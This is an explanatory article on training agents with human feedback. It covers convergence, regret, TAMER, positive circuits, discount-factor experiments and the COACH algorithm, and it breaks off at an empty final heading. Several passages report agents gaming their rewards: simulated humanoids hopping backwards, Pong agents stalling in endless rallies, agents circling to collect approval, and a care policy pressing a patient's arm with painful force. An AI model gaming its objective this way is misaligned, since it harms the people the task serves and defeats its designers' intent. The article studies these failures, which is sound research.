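# Training decision-making agents with human feedback: when it converges and how noisy or inconsistent feedback makes it fail

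## Agents, rewards and what convergence means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a decision-making system using people's judgements instead of a hand-written reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the system does, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. With human feedback, a person watches the system's behaviour and responds to it, and the training program uses those responses to adjust the system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists applications in robotics, video games, image generation and the fine-tuning of language models.

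People give feedback slowly and make mistakes, so anyone who trains an agent with human feedback wants to know whether the agent's behaviour will stabilise and whether it will then match what the person giving feedback intended.

### The decision problem

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. The standard model of its task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function that gives a number for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

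A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action the agent can take in each state. Today it is usually a neural network. Running a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, and a short clip of a trajectory is a segment. The return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 1, a distant reward counts as much as an immediate one, while with γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. How quickly rewards lose weight over time also depends on how fast the agent acts. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, mention an experiment with 5-millisecond time steps, where even γ = 0.99 left a reward one second away with only about 13% of its weight.

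For example, a delivery robot can leave its depot by route A, B or C, and each route involves many small decisions about turning, stopping and crossing. The true return is the score that the person who wants the parcels delivered would give the whole run, which is 3 for route A, 1 for route B and 0 for route C.

The value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent keeps following its policy. If the robot picks each route a third of the time, the value of standing at the depot is (3 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 1.33. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it, minus the value of the state. Route A has an advantage of about 1.67, route B of −0.33 and route C of −1.33. If the robot instead takes route C almost every time, the value of the depot drops to nearly 0 and the advantage of route B rises to about 1, even though the return from route B has not changed.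 Advantage is measured relative to the agent's current policy, so it changes as the agent learns.

### Why the reward is hard to write

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear which function would measure how well the egg is scrambled.

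A reward given only for success may be hard to learn from, even when success is easy to define. A delivery robot that earns a point only when it completes a delivery will wander for a very long time before it earns its first one. Designers usually add smaller rewards for signs of progress, such as getting closer to the address. But if the robot gains points whenever it moves closer and loses none when it moves away, it can keep earning points by driving back and forth.

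In practice, designers set rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight research teams that explained how they chose the rewards for their driving agents. All eight started with a weighted sum of terms, trained the agent, and revised the terms or their weights by hand until the driving seemed acceptable.

Rewards that have been through this process still go wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the rewards that come with several widely used simulated robot tasks. Of 67 learned policies for a simulated humanoid, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies earned about as much on the walking and crawling tasks by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place. On a simulated care task, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored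 well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. There were only two raters and both co-wrote the paper, but few other people would count hopping while facing backwards as walking.

Human feedback can replace the written rule in three ways. With approval, a person judges what the agent has just done, for example by pressing a button as the robot turns into a street, although human reaction time makes it less clear which moment the judgement applies to. With a comparison, a person watches two segments and picks the better one, which shows which one is better but not by how much. With a takeover, a person takes control when the robot is about to fail and drives it out of trouble. This supplies a better action in exactly the situations where the agent does badly, but the person must be able to do the task.

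### From interactive shaping to deep learning

Researchers called the early approval-based work interactive shaping. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes one of its first large trials, held in 2000 in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world. Users could reward and punish a software agent, also called Cobot, which chose among nine options, such as introducing two users, starting a word game or staying silent. Over five months, 254 users gave 3,171 rewards and punishments. The average reward fell, which would normally indicate failed training, but Cobot's most active trainer liked a word game called the "roll call", and the policy Cobot learned for that trainer chose it with probability 0.99. The researchers attribute the fall partly to users getting bored and partly to satisfied users no longer giving feedback. A rise or fall in reward from human feedback is therefore weak evidence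 that an agent's behaviour has improved or worsened.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) put approval-based teaching into a general framework, TAMER, in which the agent learns to predict the trainer's approval and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. These methods worked on small problems, but a deep neural network may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can judge all of it.

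In 2017 Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a reward model, a function that predicts the reward for each state and action, to a modest number of human comparisons. The agent then trained against the model while people continued to label a small fraction of its behaviour. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips.

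Such training now runs on physical robots outside the laboratory. *π*0.6* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) combined reward feedback with human corrections to train robots that fold laundry in homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) updated one shared policy using autonomous runs of 16 two-armed robots and occasional human takeovers. The reward signal recorded only success or failure, and the policy reached an average success rate of 95% over eight tasks.

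### Three things "it converges" can mean

The most modest claim is that the reward estimate settles, meaning that the fitted function approaches some fixed function as people supply more labels. This claim is about sampling error. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a typical bound, in which the human contribution to the error is proportional to √(log M / M), where M is the number of evaluators. Going from 100 evaluators to 10,000 cuts that expression from about 0.21 to 0.03. A larger sample brings the estimate closer to the judgement of the whole population of evaluators. If the population shares a misjudgement, the larger sample estimates that misjudgement more precisely but does not correct it.

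A stronger claim is that the policy reaches an optimum of the learning objective, the quantity that the algorithm maximises. Many algorithms here are policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected return. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, describe the usual guarantee as convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero and the updates stop. That point may be the best policy overall, a local optimum that is better only than nearby policies, or a flat point that is not an optimum.

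The delivery robot shows how training can stall when small changes to the policy barely change expected return. Suppose the policy keeps a score for each route and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so that a higher score means a higher probability. The rate at which expected return improves as route A's score rises equals the probability of route A times its advantage. When the robot picks all routes equally often, that rate is 0.33 × 1.67, or about 0.56. When it takes routes A and B only once in ten thousand deliveries each and route C otherwise, the rate is about 0.0003. Route A is still by far the best, but the rate is almost two thousand times smaller, so the training curve would look as if the policy had finished learning.

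For tabular policies, which have a separate parameter for every state and action, Agarwal and colleagues proved convergence to the global optimum. One variant, the natural policy gradient, comes within ε of the best possible return in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 updates, however many states there are. The result assumes exact gradients, which are unavailable when the reward is estimated from human answers. It also does not carry over to policies that share parameters between states, as neural networks do. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) points out that even with simple policies of this kind, there can be exponentially many suboptimal local maxima in the worst case.

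Convergence guarantees for learning from human feedback are often local. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues show in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that their algorithm converges to a local optimum if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage of each action. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence to an approximately stationary policy, one whose gradient is small. Under its bounds, halving the tolerance ε takes about twice as many updates and somewhat more than four times as many human responses per estimated preference.

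The claim that matters to the person training the agent is that its behaviour reaches the task objective, which is what the person wants done. Knox and Stone insist on separating the task objective from the learning objective, because the agent only has access to the latter. An agent can maximise its learning objective and still do the task badly, and many agents in their experiments did.

In the depot example, suppose a person compares runs using a camera that covers only the first stretch of road, where route B looks smoother than route A. The person prefers B to A in 73% of comparisons, A to C in 73% and B to C in 88%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which turns differences in return into probabilities of preference, these percentages correspond to returns of 2 for route B, 1 for route A and 0 for route C. With more comparisons, the reward estimate converges to these values. The policy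 then converges to choosing route B with probability 1, which is the global optimum of the learning objective. Every delivery has a true return of 1, although 3 was available. The reward model and the optimiser are both working correctly, and further training on the same kind of labels will not help.

An agent can also learn the wrong behavior when every label is correct. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play the video game Pong using comparisons that a program generated from the true score. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. Some of the agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and they kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

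A proof about an algorithm therefore applies to the task objective only if it assumes that the person's feedback reflects the task in some stated way. Much of the disagreement over whether these methods work is about that assumption.

### Regret

Convergence describes where training ends up, while regret measures how much return the agent loses along the way. In each episode, one run from start to finish, the shortfall is the expected return of the best policy minus the expected return of the policy that the agent used. Regret is the sum of these shortfalls over all K episodes.

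If the robot always takes route B, it loses 2 per delivery and its regret is 2K, which grows in step with the number of deliveries. An agent that learns should do better. Theorists usually aim for regret that grows as the square root of K:

| Deliveries (K) | Regret if the robot always takes B (2K) | Regret of 2√K | Average shortfall per delivery with 2√K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 20 | 0.2 |
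| 10,000 | 20,000 | 200 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.002 |

Total regret keeps rising in the square-root case, so the robot never quite stops making mistakes. A regret of 200 after 10,000 deliveries is equivalent to 100 trips by route B and the rest by route A. The average shortfall goes to zero, but halving it takes four times as many deliveries.

No algorithm can keep regret growing more slowly than the square root of the number of episodes, K, in every environment. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) presents the first algorithm whose expected regret matches the known lower limit up to a constant factor, once K is large enough. For episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, that limit is of order √(H³SAK). With 10 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, this is about 632√K, ignoring the constant. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the agent can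 lose at most 10 per episode, and the bound only drops below that maximum loss after about 4,000 episodes. The agent knows the reward function from the start and has to learn only how the environment responds to its actions, whereas an agent that learns from people has to learn the reward as well.

For comparisons, the definition of regret changes slightly because the agent has to run two policies to get one answer. In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) define the regret of each round as the average shortfall of the two policies. For the delivery robot, comparing route A with route B adds 1 to the regret, and comparing route B with route C adds 2.5. Comparing route A with itself adds nothing but gives no information about the alternatives. Pacchiano and colleagues proved regret bounds that grow as the square root of the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors, assuming the person's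 answers follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to the true scores.

Regret depends on which returns are used to calculate it. The robot that always takes route B has zero regret under the returns that the badly placed camera produced, but under the true returns its regret grows by 2 with every delivery.

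## Treating approval and disapproval as a reward to be maximised

The simplest way to use a person's approval is to treat it as ordinary reward. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key for approval (+1) and another for disapproval (−1). Each press is a sample of an unknown function H(s, a), the reward this trainer would give for action a in state s. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then run with an estimate of H in place of a designer's reward function.

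The designer still has to choose a discount factor. It is rarely below 0.9 with hand-written rewards, but a value that high can stop the agent from ever finishing the task when a person gives the rewards.

### TAMER

TAMER, the 2009 framework in which the agent learns to predict approval, uses a discount factor of 0. At every time step, the agent assigns credit for any new feedback, updates its model of the trainer and picks an action.

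Credit assignment is necessary because people need at least 0.2 seconds to react, and an agent may act several times a second. In mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to climb one, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that each press referred to something that happened between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. Each time step gets credit equal to the share of the window it covers. If the press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the step before it gets 0.25, and the two steps before that get 0.375 each.

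The program then updates its model by regression. It describes each step with a list of numerical features f, computed from the state and the action, and predicts the reward as a weighted sum, w·f. When a signal h arrives and the recent steps have credits c₁, c₂, …, the program computes:

F = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

error = h − w·F

w ← w + α × error × F

Here α is a small step size. If the model predicted 0.2 and the trainer gave +1, the error is 0.8, and the update changes the weights to raise the prediction for similar steps. When the trainer gives no signal, the program does not update the model, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied.

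The agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward in its present state and ignores where that action will lead. Only the ranking of the actions matters, so the model can be useful long before its predictions are accurate. The agent also usually needs no random exploration, because a trainer who dislikes an action keeps punishing it until its predicted reward drops below that of some other action, which the agent then tries. This fails if there is a good action that the trainer does not know about.

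Knox and Stone argue that the agent can ignore the future because the trainer has already looked ahead. In Tetris, for example, a badly placed piece causes trouble much later, but someone who approves of a placement has considered how it affects the rest of the game. H therefore already ranks the actions by their long-term effect, so planning would not improve the agent's choices.

TAMER agents learn very quickly, but only up to the level that the trainer can teach. Nine people trained Tetris agents this way, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could make the agent any better. The best algorithms that learned without a person eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but learned practically nothing in their first hundred games. In mountain car,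 agents trained by 19 people beat a well-tuned conventional algorithm for the first five episodes, after which it caught up.

### Why looking further ahead can make behaviour worse

Suppose a delivery robot is five steps from an address. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards it, and the episode ends when the robot arrives. The robot could also circle the block. The trainer approves of about half of those steps, so the model predicts 0.5 for each.

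With discount factor γ, going to the address is worth 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴, which equals (1 − γ⁵)/(1 − γ). Circling forever is worth 0.5/(1 − γ). Circling is therefore worth more when γ⁵ is greater than 0.5, which happens when γ is above about 0.87.

| Discount factor | Return for going to the address | Return for circling for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.77 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 4.10 | 5 |
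| 0.99 | 4.90 | 50 |
| 1 | 5 | Infinite |

The trainer could try giving a large reward on arrival. At a discount factor of 0.99, the trainer would need about 47 extra presses to make the delivery worth more than circling, and no finite number would be enough at a discount factor of 1.

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, called this the positive circuits problem. A positive circuit is a sequence of actions that returns the agent to where it started with a net gain in reward. Researchers already knew that hand-written rewards could create such circuits, and a designer who finds one can rewrite the reward. Knox and Stone argued that human trainers would create them routinely, because people give more approval than disapproval.

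Trainers tend to give more approval than disapproval, even when the agent performs badly. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals in the first quarter of the session, when the agent was usually at its worst. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or mountain car, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. The 45 included eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear even ten lines in a game.

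Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) found the same circuits in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, when they asked 39 people to teach virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping in the garden. Participants responded to each move on a scale from an uncomfortable shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers added up each participant's responses along a six-step circuit that followed the path, cut through the garden and returned to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants and averaged +1.20. A dog that maximised its total reward would therefore do better to keep walking round the circuit than to enter the house.

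Participants recognised that the dog would care about future treats. When the researchers asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, 92% said that it would. They seem to have used treats to tell the dog that a move was correct, and expected the dog to understand them that way. In a second experiment, 37 people each trained a single dog over eight simulated days, and 24 of them still gave a net reward for the circuit on the last day. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to participants who trained live learning algorithms, and again found that people strongly tended to use feedback to communicate whether an action was correct.

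### Six experiments on discounting

In 2015 Knox and Stone published six experiments on how far ahead an agent should look when its reward comes from a person. They called a task "episodic" if reaching the goal ended the run, and "continuing" if the agent then returned to the start and kept collecting reward.

| Task | Trainers | Discount factors | Type of task | Updates to state values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
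| Mountain car | 19, from stored records | 15 values from 0 to 1 | Episodic | Uneven |
| Grid world | 42 | 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99, 1 | Episodic | Even |
| Grid world | 107 | 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99, 1 | Continuing | Even |
| Grid world | 59 | 0.99 | Both | Both |
| Mountain car | 19, from stored records | 15 values from 0 to 1 | Continuing | Uneven |
| Grid world with a pit | 59 | 0.99 | Both | Both |

For the episodic mountain car experiment, Knox and Stone took reward models from 19 people who had trained TAMER agents, and trained new agents on each model for 4,000 episodes, ending any episode that reached 400 steps. With a discount factor of 1, the agents for all 19 models finished with the worst possible score, as did the agents for 18 models with a discount factor of 0.99. Many had performed well early in training and then deteriorated quickly. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents with a discount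 factor of 1, and each was repeating roughly the same circuit. For every model, the agent collected more predicted approval per episode with a discount factor of 1 than with 0, so the optimiser was working.

These trainers had originally taught agents that ignored the future, and they might have given different feedback to an agent that planned ahead. Testing this required an agent that could plan while a person was training it, so Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER. It keeps TAMER's credit assignment and reward model, but chooses actions with value iteration, a standard planning method that estimates the value V(s) of each state by repeating the update

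V(s) ← the largest value, over all actions a, of Ĥ(s, a) + γ × the expected V of the next state

where Ĥ is the current model of the trainer's reward. The program must know where each action leads. The grid world had only 30 cells and the agent moved every 800 milliseconds, so the program could update every cell about 40 times between moves. When the trainer's feedback changed the reward model, the agent's behaviour caught up within a few steps. It was therefore always close to optimal for the current model, and if it did the task badly, the objective was at fault.

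Online workers then taught a VI-TAMER agent, in the form of a robot frog, to reach water at least 19 moves away. Each worker trained an agent with one of five discount factors, and training stopped after five arrivals or 300 steps. Knox and Stone's significance tests imply that all 10 agents with a discount factor of 0 arrived five times, as did 7 of 8 with 0.7, 5 of 10 with 0.9 and 1 of 7 with 1. The groups were too small to give precise success rates, but the difference between discount factors of 0 and 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006).

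At each discount factor, no agent ever reached the water if its ratio of positive to negative reward was above a certain threshold, and every agent below the threshold reached it at least once. The threshold fell as the discount factor rose. Two-thirds of all trainers gave more positive than negative reward, including everyone in the group with a discount factor of 0, but at discount factors of 0.99 and 1 most trainers gave more negative than positive. Some of them were adapting to the agent. One trainer reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

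Adapting was rarely enough to prevent positive circuits. Knox and Stone searched the 42 reward models and found at least one such circuit in 35 of them. Half of the trainers who gave mostly disapproval had still created one.

Subtracting a constant large enough to make all the feedback negative would remove every positive circuit. The agent would then try to end the episode as soon as possible, which is fine if the only way to end it is to succeed. But a delivery robot can also end an episode by crashing, and it would do so whenever a crash was closer than the address, so the trainer could no longer decide which endings count as success.

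### Making the task continue

In an episodic task, the agent receives no more approval once it reaches the goal, so the more approval a trainer gives, the more reward the agent loses by finishing.

VI-TAMER avoids this in the continuing version of the grid world by treating arrival as a move back to the start. If the delivery robot's task continued in the same way, delivering repeatedly would earn 1 per step and be worth 1/(1 − γ), twice as much as circling the block at every discount factor below 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, delivering would be worth 100, up from 4.90 when the task ended at delivery, while circling would still be worth 50.

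If a trainer adds a positive constant c to every signal, the ranking of policies in a continuing task stays the same, because every policy's discounted return rises by c/(1 − γ). In an episodic task, the return rises most for the policies that take longest to finish, so the ranking can change.

Knox and Stone first reported the results of the continuing version in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*. With a discount factor of 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the water all five times, compared with 14 of 20 for 0.9 and 12 of 23 for 1. The low result for 1 is unsurprising, because undiscounted returns in an endless task can be infinite, which leaves the agent no sensible way to compare them. The four discount factors below 1 gave similar success rates, with no significant differences. More approval was no longer correlated with failure, and for discount factors up to 0.9 it was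 correlated with success.

Agents that looked ahead also learned something about where the goal was. Knox and Stone started the successful agents from ten cells off the best route. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of 19 reached the water from all ten, although some of these agents may have visited more of those cells during training. Knox and Stone then blocked the best route. Nine of the 19 agents found another way to the water, compared with one of 14 for a discount factor of 0.9 and none for any lower value. An agent trained with a discount factor of 0 has learned only which way to turn at each cell, which doesn't help it find another route when the way is blocked.

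Continuing the task only helps if the route to the goal earns more reward per step than the circuit. In the first dog-training experiment, Ho and colleagues found a group of 17 people who rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. With such feedback, pacing up and down the path earns about as much per step as going to the door, so sending the dog back to the start after each success would not help.

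### When value updates are uneven

VI-TAMER can update every state between moves because there are only 30. A robot arm or a video game has far too many states for this, so most reinforcement learning algorithms concentrate on states close to where the agent has been. To test whether this mattered, Knox and Stone replaced the full sweeps with a search that looked up to 40 steps ahead from the agent's current position and updated the states along the way.

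The continuing task became much harder to teach. With a discount factor of 0.99, the median agent took 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER, and far fewer agents reached it ten times. The new program also made fewer updates per step, but Knox and Stone doubted that this caused the difference, because four times as many updates would have extended the exhaustive part of the search by less than one step.

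Their explanation is that positive feedback keeps the agent near its starting point. All state values start at zero. When the trainer approves of the agent's actions near the start, the values there rise, while the values of cells the agent has not reached stay at zero. At a discount factor of 0.99, an area that yields a reward of 0.5 per step can reach a value of 50, so the agent stays there and the program keeps updating the same cells. Because the agent never goes near the goal, the trainer cannot give feedback there. Maps of the learned values fit this explanation. Many distant cells still had a value of zero even when the reward model already specified the right route.

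Raising the initial values would encourage the agent to explore. But an agent that has to try everything will often repeat actions the trainer has just punished, so the trainer will think it isn't learning. Knox and Stone suggest starting from an estimate of the average reward, which would encourage less exploration, but they did not test this.

The continuing version of mountain car, which also used uneven updates, gave similar results. Making the task continuing improved performance at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by as much as 153 steps per episode at 0.99. Performance was still best at 0.7, though not significantly better than at 0, and was poor above 0.9.

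In the last experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit to the grid world, closer to the start than the water was. The combination of VI-TAMER and the continuing task again did best. In the episodic task, however, agents with uneven updates were significantly more likely than VI-TAMER agents to reach the water ten times. Knox and Stone suspect that these agents, being weaker planners, were less likely to find the positive circuits. A better optimiser can produce worse behaviour if the objective is wrong, and this can also happen with reward models fitted to comparisons.

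### Choosing a discount factor

Knox and Stone recommend a discount factor close to 0 for practical applications where a trainer might want to teach the agent to reach a goal. They leave far-sighted learning in continuing tasks to researchers, because its one clear success came in a world small enough for the program to update every state between moves. The evidence comes from two simple tasks with two-key feedback, and a different interface or different instructions could change the results. But the argument about positive circuits applies to any task that ends at a goal, and the experiments give no reason to expect larger tasks to be easier.

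An agent with a discount factor of 0 does not plan, so it cannot fall into a positive circuit through planning. The learning problem reduces to regression, which has many well-tested methods, and the agent does not need to know where actions lead. It also responds quickly to its trainer.

In return, the trainer has to do the planning. The trainer has to show the robot which action is right in each kind of situation, not just reward it for arriving. The trainer has about a second after seeing each action to judge it by its eventual consequences. If the environment changes, the trainer may have to teach the affected part again.

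The trainer also has to know what the agent is doing and what it can sense, which is harder with a physical robot. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, used TAMER to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, including approaching an object, stopping at conversational distance from it and turning away from it. Only the feedback differed between behaviours. Knox was the only trainer, so the study does not show how well a novice would do.

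Nearly all the failed sessions came from a mismatch between what the robot was doing and what the trainer thought it was doing. The robot took a moment to start moving after choosing a new action, so the program sometimes credited feedback to the wrong action. At other times the object moved out of range of the tracking cameras, and the robot kept responding to its last known position while the trainer judged the robot by the object's real position. Knox and colleagues made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, long enough for the trainer to see and judge it, and added an alarm that sounded when the cameras lost the object.

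A discount factor of 0 does not help if the trainer's standards shift during training. TAMER can follow gradual changes by giving more weight to recent feedback, but it models each signal as depending only on the state and the action. When people trained one dog over eight days, their rewards for correct steps shrank as the dog improved, so the dog received less approval for the same action in the same place once it was better trained.

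## Treating approval and disapproval as a verdict on current behaviour

When trainers approve less often as an agent improves, they may be tired, or they may be judging each action against what the agent usually does and no longer praising actions they would praise in a beginner. In the second case, there is no fixed function H(s, a) for TAMER to learn. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) calls feedback policy-dependent if it varies with the agent's current policy.

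MacGlashan and colleagues designed an experiment to separate this explanation from fatigue. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The researchers told them that earlier training had left the dog bad, alright or good at the task, and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. Each worker watched three runs and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50. The dog behaved in one of the three ways for the first two runs, but in the third run every dog took the detour. The workers' ratings for the first step of that run were:

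| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Ratings from the group that had just seen bad behaviour differed significantly from those in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. All three groups rated an identical step, and everyone had been training for the same number of runs, so fatigue cannot explain the difference.

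A method that assumes fixed feedback treats the +9.8 and the −18.3 as two noisy measurements of the same quantity, so its estimate depends on how many ratings came from each stage of training. It also lowers its estimate of the correct action's value, because approval for that action shrinks once the agent performs it reliably.

### Replacing the critic with a person

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm by MacGlashan and colleagues, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage. When the policy changes, the advantage changes in the same direction as the workers' ratings.

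COACH is a policy-gradient method. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and ρ for its expected return. A standard theorem gives the direction in which ρ rises fastest:

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of action a in state s, d(s) measures how often the policy visits s, with later visits discounted, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a in s and following the policy afterwards. Nobody can compute this sum for a large task, but an agent that runs its policy samples states and actions from it. Each step therefore gives an estimate of the gradient:

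θ ← θ + α × Q(s, a) × ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the fact that the agent takes some actions more often than others.

Subtracting from Q(s, a) any number v(s) that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged. The action probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0, and the subtracted part contributes v(s) × 0 = 0. If v(s) is the value of the state, Q(s, a) − v(s) is the advantage.

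Ordinary actor-critic algorithms learn a second function, the critic, to estimate the advantage. After each step, the critic compares the reward plus the discounted value of the new state with the value of the old one. COACH has no critic and uses the person's feedback f instead:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

If the trainer's feedback f equals the advantage on average, the average update points in a direction that increases expected return, which is why COACH converges to a local optimum. COACH doesn't need to fit a reward model. The trainer has to consider the future effects of actions, as with TAMER, and also work out the agent's current policy by watching it.

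Suppose that three actions in some state are worth 0, 1 and 2. The advantage of the middle action changes sign as the agent learns:

| Probabilities of the actions worth 0, 1 and 2 | Value of the state | Advantage of the action worth 1 | Advantage of the action worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.85 | +1.85 |
| 1/3 each | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 1.85 | −0.85 | +0.15 |

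A trainer who praises the middle action while the agent is doing badly and punishes it later is therefore not being inconsistent. Approval for the best action falls from 1.85 to 0.15, so the trainer can gradually stop responding. When the trainer is silent, f is 0 and the policy doesn't change.

The dog experiment only partly fits this account. If a dog always takes the detour, the advantage of taking it again is zero, but workers gave such dogs average feedback of −18.3. They seem to have punished the dogs for failing to improve. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on earlier behaviour, but weaker evidence that it equals the advantage.

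### Reaction time and credit for earlier actions

MacGlashan and colleagues trained a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so the robot took 6 to 24 more actions before the feedback arrived. Their real-time version of COACH assigns each signal to the action taken d steps earlier. They set d to 6, or about 0.2 seconds.

For slower reactions, the program keeps an eligibility trace, a running total of past policy gradients in which older ones fade:

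e ← λe + the value of ∇π/π for the action d steps ago

θ ← θ + α × f × e

For ordinary signals, MacGlashan and colleagues set the decay rate λ, which is between 0 and 1, to 0.95, so an action loses half its weight in slightly under half a second. An action 0.8 seconds before the button press has about 40% of the weight of one 0.2 seconds before it. They also gave the trainer a special +4 reward with a λ of 0.9999. At that rate, an action from two minutes earlier keeps about 70% of its weight, so one press can reinforce a long sequence of actions.

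Whether training works can depend on the assumed feedback delay. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes tests of Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, on an Atari bowling game. Deep TAMER performed well when delays were modelled as spread evenly between 0.28 and 4 seconds, but far worse with a gamma distribution, which concentrates them around a peak. *GUIDE* (2024) avoids some of this difficulty by having trainers hover a mouse over a scale, which gives a score at every time step, but it still assumes one constant delay for all its studies.

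An eligibility trace also makes COACH more sensitive to the kind of feedback it receives. Without a trace, a trainer who adds a constant amount of approval to every signal does not change the average update, because the constant cancels. With a trace, each signal also reinforces earlier actions, so actions that lead to longer runs receive more of the extra approval, and positive circuits can reappear. This problem does not arise if the feedback is the advantage, because the average advantage of the policy's future actions is zero.

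### The robot trials

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It could move forward or backward, turn either way or do nothing. A co-author used a game controller to train the robot to perform five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. COACH learned all five, each in under two minutes, including the time spent checking the result. TAMER learned the three simplest, which were following the ball, keeping a set distance from it and hiding from it.

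The other two behaviours required the trainer to build on earlier lessons. To make the robot go back and forth between the two objects, the trainer taught it to approach the ball and turn away when close, then to do the same with the cylinder. With TAMER, the robot forgot part of the first lesson during the second and drifted off course. To teach the robot to go to the cylinder, the trainer used the ball as a lure, led the robot to the cylinder and gave a single +4, but TAMER cannot reinforce such a long sequence.

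The researchers also constructed a case in which TAMER consistently unlearned a correct behaviour. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it could see the ball and move forward if it could see only the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay by giving many rapid rewards, which the program added together, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer gave it one reward for staying, it moved forward.

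This happens because TAMER treats the reward as a measurement. If the model predicts 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward, a reward of 1 for staying gives an error of −4, and a large enough update lowers the prediction for staying below 3. In COACH, by contrast, any positive signal makes the action it refers to more likely.

The trials do not show how well COACH would work for most people. The only trainer knew the algorithm and deliberately varied the feedback's strength and reduced it over time, which is the training style COACH was designed for. The researchers described the results without reporting success rates.

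### What the convergence proofs cover

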